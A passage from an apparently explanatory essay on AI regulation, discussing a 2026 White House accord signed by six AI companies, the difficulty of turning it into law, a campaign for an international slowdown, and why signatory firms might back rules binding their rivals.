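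Such a law would be hard to get. The Accord says it "may make sense to codify these steps," but on the day he signed it Trump also promised never to "stifle" AI. Soon after Amodei's appeal, ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reported that the industry was divided too. An American law would also leave developers working in China free to continue. Some campaigners have therefore turned to governments rather than companies. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes Team Human, a new movement that demands an international agreement to slow AI down.

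Companies that have already conceded may become allies, as the national chains did in 1963. Once the six signatories are paying for auditors, a law requiring Microsoft and Amazon to do the same would cost the signatories little and remove any advantage the other two had from staying out. A developer that had stopped training would have a much stronger interest in making its rivals stop. OpenAI was in a similar position after it paused its most advanced training in September 2026, but its interest in restraining others would weaken as soon as it resumed.
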